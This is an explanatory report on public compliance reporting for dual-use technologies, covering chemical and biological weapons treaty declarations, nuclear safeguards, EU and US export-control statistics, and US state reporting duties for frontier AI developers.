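# Public compliance reporting for dual-use technologies and for AI developers

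## What a compliance report is and who reports on whom

A compliance report is a written account of whether a state or firm has followed a rule or kept a promise. Governments and international bodies have written such reports for decades about technologies with both civilian and weapons uses, including toxic chemicals, microbes, nuclear material and certain computers. Since 2026, US state laws have also imposed reporting duties on some developers of artificial intelligence (AI). How far a reader can rely on a report depends on who wrote it and how much the writer could know, both of which vary a good deal.

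### Dual-use technology and why bans rarely fit it

Dual-use technology means goods, materials, software or knowledge with both civilian and weapons uses. The European Union uses a slightly wider definition. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an official summary of the EU regulation, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, with civil and military uses.

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Fermenters, the tanks used to grow microbes for vaccines, can also grow the anthrax bacterium. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need, but they can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suitable for a bomb. A computer fast enough to forecast the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion, and the EU's control list has a separate category for computers.

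No government could ban chlorine or vaccine plants and keep the benefits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties renounce chemical weapons altogether, deals with the difficulty by using two different tests. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, Article II treats a munition as a chemical weapon if its makers specifically designed it to harm people through toxic chemicals. That test looks at the object. For the chemicals themselves, and for the precursors from which a producer makes them, the test is purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for something the treaty permits, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

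- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

The clause about types and quantities matters because a permitted purpose is easy to claim. Suppose a firm holds a nerve-agent precursor and calls it research stock. That would be plausible for a few grams but not for several tonnes, and an inspector can check the amount without having to judge the firm's intent. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Fundamental Provisions*, describes the clause as an objective element that guards against abuse of the intent test. The treaty applies the same logic to trade. According to the US analysis *CWC Article by Article*, its preamble favours free trade in chemicals,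 provided the trade serves purposes the treaty does not prohibit.

Export controls also require exporters to report on the recipient. An EU exporter who applies for a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what. A general authorisation covers many shipments to Japan, the United States and a few other close partners. An unlisted item still needs a licence if it is intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Authorities refuse only a small share of dual-use trade by value. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts authorised trade in 2024 at 77.6 billion euros, against 487 refusals worth 0.2 billion. These totals don't show whether the authorities refused the right exports.

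Laws also use quantity to decide who must report at all. The US state laws on AI apply to a "frontier developer", a firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A regulator can apply that threshold before anyone knows what the model can do, but it measures the computation used in training and only indirectly the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, called such thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised lawmakers to provide for changing both the thresholds and the unit of measurement.

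Compliance reports exist because inspectors can't always tell from a dual-use item alone whether its owner has broken the rules. A shell designed for nerve gas is a violation in itself, but chlorine also has lawful uses. An inspector who finds a tank of it needs the owner's account of its purpose, a record of amounts and perhaps a list of customers before drawing any conclusion.

### Three kinds of report

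The owner's account is a self-declaration, a statement that a state or firm makes about its own relevant activities because a rule or commitment calls for it. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes U.S. declarations for chemicals. Commercial plants above certain levels of activity must file annual declarations about past and anticipated work and admit inspectors. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit similar yearly data returns, called confidence-building measures. AI developers also report on themselves. Declarants know the facts best but also have the strongest motive to omit some of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore argued for a "trust but verify" approach to AI, in which developers publish information about their systems and outsiders with legal protection test the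 claims.

An inspectorate's report is based on checks by someone other than the party it covers. In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards, meaning accounting checks and inspections of nuclear material, in 190 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which is known as the broader conclusion. Those 75 were among 137 states that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Being outside the 75 does not by itself mean a state is under suspicion. The European Union told the agency's Board of Governors in 2026 that evaluations were still under way for 63 states with both agreements.

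Inspectors depend on access that they can lose. The IAEA's Director General told its Board that inspection of Iranian nuclear installations stopped completely after the attacks on them in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Biological weapons have no inspectorate. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue of agreements, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), records that the United States rejected a proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

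One government can also assess the others, with or without their cooperation. The main example is the annual US arms control report, for which the State Department draws on intelligence, diplomacy, open sources, cooperative verification and anything the assessed country chooses to provide. The report can therefore cover places that no inspector visits, and the 2025 edition has chapters on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the biological convention. But the assessing government is also a party to the dispute. When the first Trump administration was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on reconnaissance flights, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department blamed others while offering little evidence. The complaint has some force, but much of the supporting intelligence is in classified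 annexes, so readers outside government can't tell whether the department had little evidence or only published little of it.

The U.S. State Department also reviews the United States' own conduct in the first part of the same document, and finds that the country complied with all its obligations in 2024. That finding is a self-declaration and deserves the same caution as any other, regardless of how reliable the chapters on other countries are.

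### Timing and readership

Most of these reports are periodic. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the President must send the arms control report to congressional committees by 15 April each year. If he misses that date, the Director of National Intelligence must submit a separate assessment of other nations by 15 June. The IAEA reports on safeguards each year to its General Conference, the assembly of its member states. One such report covered July 2024 to June 2025.

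A fixed date helps because no official has to decide that a matter is serious enough to raise, and because old questions are harder to drop. The US statute requires each edition to discuss every significant issue from earlier editions until the parties have resolved it and the committees have been told how. The 2025 entry on Burma seems to follow from that rule. The department had no new concerns to report, but it repeated the concerns about past nuclear work that it had described in 2011 and 2012.

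Compliance reports can appear long after the events they cover. The 2025 edition covers January to December 2024, so a breach in the first week of January might not be reported until fifteen months later. The European Commission sent its figures for 2024 to the Council in June 2026.

Event-triggered reports cover developments between scheduled reports. In 2017 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to notify it within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, deployed or tested a system inconsistent with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The duty lasted only as long as the treaty. Under a more general provision in the notes to the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the President of any suspected treaty breach that is missing from the latest annual report or differs significantly from what it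 contains. The President then refers the case to the Secretary of State for a review across government. A request can also trigger a report. The IAEA produced *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) because the Board asked the Director General for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material. Under the AI laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the authorities about a critical safety incident, as defined in the statute, within a set time.

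Many reports are public only in part. The US arms control report has an unclassified text and secret annexes, and the State Department warns that some findings may appear only in the annexes. A country's absence from the public text is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. The IAEA publishes how many states received each conclusion, but its Director General described the September 2025 agreement on resuming inspections in Iran as "not a public one". The EU's export report is limited by aggregated data. Licences that let one exporter ship many items to many countries made up 47 per cent of authorised value in 2024, and the Commission could not break them down precisely by item or destination.

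### Four yardsticks

A report needs something to measure conduct against, and the choice affects what a bad result means.

The firmest yardstick is a treaty obligation, which binds a state under international law. The US State Department reserves the words "compliance" and "violation" for this case, and notes that a violation may open the way to legal remedies. (A separate label, "compliance concern", covers cases in which doubt about the facts or the law prevents a determination.)

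Governments also make political commitments, which they intend to keep but which are not legally binding. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states that restrict missile exports. The department uses the word "adherence" for such commitments. A single regime can include both kinds of commitment. For example, a state that keeps no biological weapons but never submits its yearly confidence-building return complies with the Biological Weapons Convention but does not adhere to a political commitment its parties have added. This distinction is not always kept, and the statute behind the US report uses "adherence" for binding obligations too. Below, "compliance" means meeting a binding obligation and "adherence" means meeting a political commitment.

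National law binds firms and individuals, whom treaties seldom bind directly. An American chemical company must follow the US regulations that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. An exporter in France or Poland must follow the EU's dual-use export regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A public authority with power over the firm assesses its compliance, and violations can lead to a fine or prosecution.

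The last standard for judging a firm's compliance is its own published promises. In AI these usually take the form of a frontier AI framework, a developer's account of how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Such promises can be more specific than any statute because the developer knows the technology. But each firm sets its own standard, so a developer with strict promises may break one while a careless competitor with vague promises breaks none. A table of kept and broken promises is therefore weak evidence of which firm is safer. Where a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, breaking a promise also breaks the law, but some firms' promises are still stricter than others'.

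### The main regimes

| Regime | Who reports | On whom | To whom | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Firms and states; OPCW inspectors | Themselves; inspected sites and states | National authorities and the OPCW; member states | Yearly declarations; after inspections | Summary figures; most plant-level data stay confidential |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States | Themselves | The other parties, through a UN office | Yearly | Returns that the submitting state agrees to publish |
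| Nuclear safeguards | States; IAEA | Themselves; the inspected states | IAEA; its Board and General Conference | Regularly, and on request | Yearly conclusions and some country reports |
| EU dual-use export controls | National authorities, then the European Commission | Exports and their own licensing decisions | European Parliament and Council | Yearly | Totals by type of item, destination and licence |
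| Annual US arms control report | State Department, through the President | The United States and other states | Committees of Congress | Yearly, by 15 April | Unclassified text without the secret annexes |
| US state laws on AI developers | Frontier developers | Themselves | The public; state authorities for incidents | At model release; after an incident | Frameworks and transparency reports |

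### From declaration to action

All these arrangements follow the same steps. A state or firm declares what it is doing. An inspector, an intelligence service or an outside evaluator checks the declaration against other information. An assessor then grades the conduct against one of the yardsticks and produces a finding. Officials decide how much of the finding to publish, and governments decide how to act on it.

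Few regimes carry out every step. The biological convention has declarations but no inspectors. The EU's export report counts licences, refusals and infringements without grading any country's conduct. The US government can grade a state that has declared nothing to it. An omission from a declaration will pass through all the later steps unless the checker has a source of information that the declarant does not control. In the nuclear case, the additional protocol addresses this by helping inspectors look for material that a state has not declared.

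Whoever writes a compliance report has less control over action than over any other step. If two successive US reports find a designated nation short of full compliance with its binding nonproliferation commitments, the U.S. Code requires the second to assess what would compensate for the violations, but it does not require the President to do any of it. The State Department describes diplomacy as its first resort, and the Congressional Research Service lists sanctions among the harsher tools. The research service also notes the standing objection from critics of arms control that, without strict enforcement, one side ends up keeping the agreement while the other does not.

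## Collecting declarations from chemical plants and states

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments collect yearly declarations from chemical firms and pass them to the OPCW. In the United States, the rules are in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, from part 710 onward, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. A firm checks which class its chemical belongs to and files a declaration with the bureau if the year's quantity exceeds a threshold.

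### Schedules and thresholds

The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 713*, has three toxic chemicals and eleven entries for precursors. One precursor, thiodiglycol, is used in some inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in bulk. The Bureau's *Part 714* lists phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride among them.

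Firms must also declare large-scale production of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 715* defines these "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals" broadly enough to include most carbon compounds with a definite formula, such as acetone. They matter because a plant that makes them may have equipment that could make more dangerous ones. Polymers, refinery products, food ingredients and anything made by a biological process are exempt.

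The thresholds below are those in force in 2026. The inspection terms come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*.

| Class | Activity that counts | Firm declares above (per year) | OPCW may inspect above (per year) | Notice of a routine visit | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g in total | 100 g in total | 24 hours before arrival in the country | Set by site agreement |
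| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: PFIB, a toxic gas, and the Amiton family of nerve agents | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2: precursors such as thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
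| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |

For Schedule 2, a firm compares each activity at each plant with the threshold separately. In one of the bureau's examples, a plant produces 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kilograms. Neither figure exceeds the one-tonne threshold, so the plant has nothing to declare, provided it was also below the threshold in the two earlier years. By the same rule, a site with three plants that each produce 900 kilograms declares nothing, although together they produce 2.7 tonnes.

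Mixtures also have a concentration cut-off, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered to 10 per cent for the group of chemicals that includes PFIB. A plant that produces 130 kilograms of PFIB in a mixture at 12 per cent concentration must declare all 130, but at 8 per cent the same quantity counts as zero. A firm could therefore stay under the declaration thresholds by diluting its product or spreading production over several plants. Britain closes part of this gap by collecting data on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without any minimum quantity. It sends the OPCW national totals for the amounts below the treaty thresholds.

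The rules are intricate enough that the regulator has made a mistake in them. *Part 713* gives exporters an example in which 3 kilograms of Amiton must be reported because it exceeds "1 kilogram", but the rule sets the threshold for Amiton at 100 kilograms. A firm that followed the example would file a report that the rule doesn't require. The bureau returns unnecessary filings and keeps no copy, which protects business secrets.

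US firms must declare their past activities by 28 February, about a month before the government's deadline at the OPCW. Schedule 2 producers must also declare their expected activities for the following year by 3 September. Less dangerous chemicals require less detail. Firms report quantities of most Schedule 2 chemicals to the nearest 10 kilograms, but for Schedule 3 they only choose a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes.

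### A worked example

Suppose a site has three plants, each making a single product. Last year the first made 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the second 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and the third 900 tonnes of acetone. The firm made similar quantities in earlier years and plans no change.

The firm must declare all three. It reports the thiodiglycol as 6,000 kilograms and the phosphorus trichloride as within the 30-to-200-tonne range. For the acetone, it reports a product group code, the approximate number of plants and a production range. By September, it also files how much thiodiglycol it expects to produce in the coming year.

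Only the acetone makes the site open to routine inspection. Six tonnes of thiodiglycol is below the 10-tonne inspection threshold, and 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride is below the 200-tonne threshold for that chemical. Acetone is the least worrying of the three, but an inspection of an acetone plant covers more than acetone. Inspectors aim in particular to verify that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. The firm must also brief them on all scheduled chemicals at the facility, declared or not, so they should learn about the thiodiglycol.

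Now suppose the firm decides in spring to make 11 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It must declare the change at least 15 days before the extra production begins, and the site becomes open to inspection under the stricter Schedule 2 terms, with 48 hours' notice and up to four days on site. Even if the firm later cuts production, the site remains open to inspection under these terms if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years.

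### What inspectors check, and how often they come

When the OPCW announces a visit to an American plant, the bureau asks the owner for consent. If the owner hasn't given it within four hours, the bureau seeks a warrant. The visit starts with a briefing of at most three hours. Inspectors then look over the plant, including storage, reaction vessels and waste handling, and may interview staff and take photographs. They can compare the declaration with the records behind it, including those of declared chemicals entering and leaving the site. They may also take samples, but these are tested only for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the parties agree otherwise. If the final report shows that the declaration was wrong, the firm has 45 days from the bureau's follow-up letter to correct it.

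The OPCW doesn't inspect most declared plants in a given year. Parties have declared several thousand inspectable industrial sites, while the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. The earlier norm was 241 a year, and the OPCW was expected to return to it in 2026. The treaty also limits the number of inspections per country, so in the United States, Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together can receive no more than 20 a year.

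For Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) gives the number of declaring organisations and inspections for every year since 1997. In 2025, one organisation declared Schedule 1 work, nine declared Schedule 2 work, none declared Schedule 3 production and 66 declared unscheduled organic chemicals. In a separate count, 253 organisations contributed to the national totals.

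The OPCW made five inspections in Britain that year. Three were at producers of unscheduled organic chemicals, and one of these included sampling. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where inspectors visited the Schedule 1 facility and the store for old chemical weapons. From 2023 to 2025, the OPCW made 13 inspections at British producers of unscheduled chemicals, or roughly one for every sixteen declarations. The department says inspectors left no unresolved issues in 2025, which is reassuring about the sites they visited, but those sites are a small sample.

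### The biological returns

The Biological Weapons Convention has a much thinner system. Its parties agreed on the confidence-building measures in 1986 and revised the forms in 1991 and 2011. Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The current forms cover:

- laboratories with the highest level of biological containment, and national biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
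- policy on publishing biological research
- laws and regulations that implement the treaty
- offensive and defensive research programmes since 1946
- factories that make vaccines for people

These headings were chosen because the subjects they cover could cause suspicion if governments didn't report them. Other governments could mistake an undisclosed defence laboratory for a weapons laboratory, or an unexplained outbreak for an accident at one. When a government lists the laboratory, its funding and its contractors, other governments can compare that information with scientific papers and satellite pictures.

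For most of the measures' history, fewer than half the parties sent submissions, but the US State Department counted more than 110 submissions in 2024 among 186 parties, about 59 per cent. Only a minority of governments make their submissions public. The other submissions are on a website restricted to the parties.

No one is responsible for checking the returns. The Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva, collects and circulates them, but the parties never gave it authority to judge their accuracy. It doesn't routinely translate them, so a return in Russian or Arabic may get few readers elsewhere. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol, and negotiations on it collapsed in 2001.

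A new treaty also wouldn't remove the technical difficulty of setting weight thresholds for microbes. Chemical thresholds work because a militarily useful quantity of a chemical weapon usually weighs tonnes, and someone has to buy the ingredients. Because microbes multiply, a laboratory can keep a freezer vial and grow a large stock from it in days or weeks, then destroy the stock and clean the fermenter. A rule like the one for thiodiglycol, which sets one weight for declaration and ten times that for inspection, has no good biological equivalent. Inspectors could still visit laboratories and compare equipment, staff and records with the stated purpose, but they would rely more on judgement and less on measured quantities.

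### How declarations go wrong

The easiest failure to see is a missing declaration. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (April 2026) lists which parties filed and when. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 parties had submitted declarations on their activities in 2025. For 2024, 76 had filed by the same point, and late returns raised the total to 101 over the following year. The Convention has 193 parties, so about 90 had still sent nothing for 2024 twelve months after it was due. Many of them probably have no industry to declare, but the lack of a declaration doesn't establish that.

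Late filing is weak evidence of bad faith. The OPCW's two lists show that 31 states filed for 2024 but missed the deadline for 2025. They include Iran, but also Denmark, Ireland and Singapore. Only three of the 31 (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) had told the OPCW that they expected difficulties, as its Executive Council asks parties to do. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, one day before its declaration for 2025 was due. The OPCW also gives 5 December 2024 as the date of Uzbekistan's declaration for 2024, nearly four weeks before the year ended. That might be a clerical error, or Uzbekistan may have presented an estimate as a record of past activity.

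Of the 101 declarations for 2024, 11 were "nil" declarations, meaning that the state reported no declarable activities. A nil declaration is better than none because the government has made a claim that others can test. States can also enter nil for a single category. Britain did so for Schedule 3 plants, and its annual report likewise shows no organisation declaring Schedule 3 production. The match is only a modest check because both figures come from the British government, but a mismatch would have been a reason to ask for an explanation.

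American firms must also distinguish between a zero and a blank on their forms. If a plant made a Schedule 2 chemical above the threshold two years ago and none since, the firm enters "0" for production and leaves the boxes for other activities blank. Officials can see from the zero which activity made the plant subject to declaration.

A nil return can also be accurate and still give little assurance that a state is complying with the treaty. Sudan filed one for 2024. In May 2025 the United States announced that it had concluded Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. Press reports named chlorine as the agent. Chlorine is on no schedule and isn't an organic compound, so states don't have to include its production in their annual industry declarations, even though using it as a weapon violates the treaty.

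A declaration that nothing has changed is harder to interpret. The biological forms let a government tick "nothing new to declare" instead of filling in a section again. US producers of unscheduled chemicals can similarly submit a one-page form certifying that last year's information still holds, and the bureau then declares the plant to the OPCW using the old data. Often nothing has changed, and these options avoid needless copying. But an official can also tick the box every year without asking the laboratories, and the form looks the same. One way to tell the two cases apart is to look for changes that should have prompted an update, such as a new high-containment laboratory reported in the newspapers. Inspectors can find such discrepancies on site in the chemical system, but the biological system depends on another government or an outside researcher noticing them.

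Omitted sites are the most serious problem, because routine inspections go only to declared ones. According to UNIDIR (2026), 14 states had declared 97 chemical weapons factories since the Convention took effect, and by August 2025 all of them had been destroyed or converted to peaceful use. These figures cover only declared factories, and Syria shows how much they can leave out. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the OPCW doubted for years that the declaration was complete. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors could visit suspected locations with the new authorities' help. The OPCW's Director-General said in July 2025 that the former authorities had "continuously, but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead his staff about the programme's extent (OPCW, 2025). In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred other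 sites may have been involved, though some of these leads may turn out to be irrelevant (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory, even if the site was never declared. Under the US rules, the government gets 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is an open accusation and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found no violation.

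The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange under the biological measures in 1987 but left out the large secret weapons programme it was running at the time. Other governments learned about the programme mainly from defectors. Russia acknowledged past offensive work in 1992, although the US government says an offensive programme continues.

### Whether an unchecked declaration is worth having

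The argument against relying on declarations is that lying in them is easy. A state with a secret programme can file on time, list its vaccine factories accurately and leave out one building. If nobody visits, its return looks as good as an honest one. In a table of submission rates, it may even rank above a poor country that has no programme but misses the deadline because its two officials are overworked. Ministers may also take a full set of returns as evidence that the treaty is working, and stop paying for better evidence.

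The objection is right that a declaration isn't evidence of compliance, whether it is the Soviet one from 1987 or a complete one from any government today. But declarations have other uses, and two of them don't depend on the declarant's honesty.

First, a specific claim can be contradicted later. If a government declares four high-containment laboratories and a satellite or a former employee reveals a fifth, the government has to explain the difference. Without a declaration, it could say that it had never hidden anything. Syria's former government had submitted a declaration, which the OPCW could compare with samples and later with the sites themselves. The comparison took more than a decade, though, and required information the government didn't control.

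Second, a state has to find out what is on its territory before it can declare it. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year to assemble its chemical declarations. Without that work, a government might not know which university holds a dangerous agent or which firm has begun making a precursor. The benefit is lost if an official just copies last year's form. Honest but badly informed governments benefit most, and they are probably more numerous than those that cheat.

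Openness may also prevent mistaken suspicion of honest states with biological defence programmes. But disclosure can increase suspicion instead, since a hostile government can cite a declared defence laboratory as proof of a weapons programme. It is hard to measure how much suspicion the returns have prevented.

The unchecked returns seem worth the modest effort they take, as long as nobody treats them as verification. They are more useful when they are detailed, because a return that names a laboratory, its location and its funding can be shown to be false, while a ticked box leaves very little to test. Most chemical declarations also go unchecked in any one year, because the OPCW visits so few plants, but plant managers know that inspectors could arrive with a few days' notice and ask for the records.

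## Reporting on exports of dual-use goods

An application for an export licence is also a declaration, but an official has to decide on it before the goods leave the country. Governments compile their annual export reports from the records of these decisions.

### From one licence to a national total

Suppose a firm in an EU country wants to sell two large fermenters to a vaccine maker in Brazil for 1.4 million euros. The firm's application to the licensing authority lists an item code, a destination, an end user and a value, and the authority adds its decision. The code for fermenters on the EU control list is 2B352. The 2 stands for materials processing, one of the list's ten categories, and the B for production equipment. The 3 means that the control originated in the Australia Group, an arrangement among states that restrict exports useful for chemical and biological weapons.

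At the end of the year, the authority adds the sale to its totals without naming the firm or its customer. The control list has more than 1,800 items, so the European Commission groups them into 52 broader types for its report. The fermenters appear as one licence worth 1.4 million euros, once under their type of item and again under Brazil.

Authorities get this much detail only from individual licences, which allow one exporter to supply one customer. Global licences, which cover many items and countries, often have only an estimated or open-ended value. Firms don't apply for general authorisations. They tell their authority that they have started using one, and governments voluntarily give the Commission data on later use.

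### The European Union's report

Article 26 of Regulation 2021/821 requires the European Commission to report every year on authorisations, denials and prohibitions, and on how national authorities administer and enforce the controls. The Commission published the first edition under this regulation in January 2025, with licence data for 2022. The delay between the end of the year covered and publication has shrunk from about 25 months for that edition to 18 for the latest, on 2024.

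| Kind of authorisation | Number in 2024 | Value (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| EU general | 89,388 | 9 |
| National general | 23,406 | 1 |
| Individual | 18,549 | 24 |
| Global | at most about 2,100 | 36.5 |
| All kinds, including some smaller ones | 133,470 | 77.6 |

The figure for global licences is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the three kinds above it from the total. Global licences therefore make up less than 2 per cent of authorisations, despite their large share of the value. Because many of their values are estimates, the total value measures what governments allowed rather than what firms shipped.

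The destination tables for individual licences can mislead because they leave out much of the trade with the United States, which goes under a general authorisation. China received 36 per cent of individual licences by value, or 9.6 billion euros, against 10 per cent for the United States. When the Commission combines individual and general authorisations, China's share is 25 per cent and the American share is 21 per cent. The tables also rank goods by value, which is a poor guide to danger. A pair of fermenters would barely change the totals, while nuclear materials, plants and equipment lead the individual licences with 9.2 billion euros.

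Figures from different charts are also inconsistent. The headline value of individual export licences is 24 billion euros, but the percentages in the breakdown by item imply a total of about 34 billion. This is probably partly because the breakdown also includes licences for brokering, transit and technical assistance, and because one licence can cover several types of item.

The regulation requires more detail on cyber-surveillance items, because governments can use them for repression. For these goods the European Commission counts applications as well as decisions:

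- Member states received 320 applications in 2024, for 71 destinations.
- Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software, which breaks into devices.
- Authorities issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials. In 2023 they had issued 330 and 20.

There were 14 fewer decisions than applications. Some applicants may have withdrawn or still been waiting for a decision at the end of the year, and some of the decisions may concern applications from 2023. Authorities denied about 4 per cent of the cases they decided in 2024, down from nearly 6 per cent. There were so few denials that a handful of unusual applications could explain the change.

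### British and American figures

The *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* covers both military and dual-use items, while the EU report covers only dual-use items. The UK also publishes licensing statistics every quarter, so outsiders can notice a change in policy towards a country much sooner than they could from the EU report.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security reports to Congress by fiscal year, which runs from October to September. It gives the number of licence applications it approved, denied or "returned without action", for instance because the item needed no licence or the exporter had left out information. US law keeps the individual applications confidential. The bureau also reports on its end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign customer to see whether the goods are there and how the customer uses them.

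These differences make it hard to rank governments by strictness. Even within the EU data, the refusal rate depends on the denominator. The 487 denials in 2024 come to 0.4 per cent of all decisions if every use of a general authorisation is counted, but 2.6 per cent if only individual licences are. The higher figure is a better guide to how officials treat applications, since a firm using a general authorisation hasn't asked for a decision. A government that required individual licences for harmless goods could lower its refusal rate without approving anything dangerous.

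### A table cell that identifies an exporter

More detail would help outsiders judge licensing decisions, but it can also expose a firm's business. Suppose the fermenter maker's government publishes this table for biological equipment:

| | India | Turkey | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Value (million euros) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

Few firms make large fermenters, so a competitor that lost the Brazilian contract will know who won it. It now also learns the price from the Brazil column. If it knows that the factory bought two tanks, it can work out that each cost 700,000 euros.

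Blanking only the Brazil column doesn't help, because a reader can subtract 5.0 and 2.6 from the total of 9.0 to get 1.4. The government has to hide another column as well, or merge Brazil with other countries. A figure that combines two firms' licences would still reveal too much, since each firm could subtract its own sale to find the other's. For this reason, statistical offices often require at least three contributors to a cell.

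Each of these remedies also removes information about compliance. A single licence for an unusual destination is the entry an outside analyst would most want to see, and also the one most likely to identify a firm. The Commission's main report on 2024 charts cyber-surveillance applications by item and by destination separately, so readers can see that firms applied 18 times to export intrusion software, but not which countries it was for.

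### What licence totals leave out

Licence statistics count trade that governments permitted. They don't measure diversion, which happens when goods reach a user or purpose other than the one on the licence. If the Brazilian factory resold its fermenters to a weapons laboratory, the EU's table would still record a lawful sale of 1.4 million euros to Brazil. Goods smuggled without a licence wouldn't appear in the table.

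The enforcement figures come closer to measuring breaches. Member states reported 270 infringements in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and 144 penalties, up from 122. They also carried out 1,353 compliance audits and had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls. The rise in infringements could mean more exporters broke the rules or officials caught more of them. Dividing penalties by infringements wouldn't give the share of infringements punished, because some penalties may concern cases from earlier years.

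A fall in denials is just as ambiguous, because officials may have become more lenient or exporters may have stopped applying for sales they expected officials to refuse. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need records of individual cases, including applications that firms withdrew after an informal warning.

Evidence of diversion usually comes from outside the licensing system. In 2024 the EU extended its restrictions on exports to Russia based partly on information from the battlefield. An investigator who finds a European chip in a Russian missile can try to trace it back through the dealers who handled it. The licence record helps with this because it names the customer that the exporter declared, which the published totals leave out.

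### Reports that name foreign suppliers and buyers

The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act also requires the US President to report to Congress every six months on suspected transfers. The reports name foreign individuals, companies and government bodies when there is credible information that they transferred certain goods, services or technology to one of those countries or acquired them from it. The Act covers items on five multilateral control lists, and others that could make a material contribution to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, so a supplier can be reported for a machine that falls just below a list's technical limits.

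The report goes to Congress, while the public sees a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, naming those the State Department has sanctioned. The U.S. State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) named six in January: a North Korean citizen, a North Korean state body, and companies from Lebanon, China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. For two years, US agencies may not buy from them, assist them or sell them arms, unless the Secretary of State decides otherwise. The government also denies them new licences for controlled exports and suspends existing ones.

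The next round took effect on 24 July 2026. 24.kg (2026), a Kyrgyz news agency, counted nine organisations and 13 individuals from Russia, Malaysia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, China and Taiwan. The organisations included a Chinese maker of carbon fibre products. According to the Kyiv Independent's *US hits Russian military entities, citizens with sanctions*, the list also included the Russian Ground Forces and the Main Missile and Artillery Directorate. An army can be listed because the Act applies to buyers as well as suppliers. The State Department made the decision public on 4 August, as the Ukrainian outlet Babel reported in *The US has imposed new sanctions against Russian Defense Ministry structures*.

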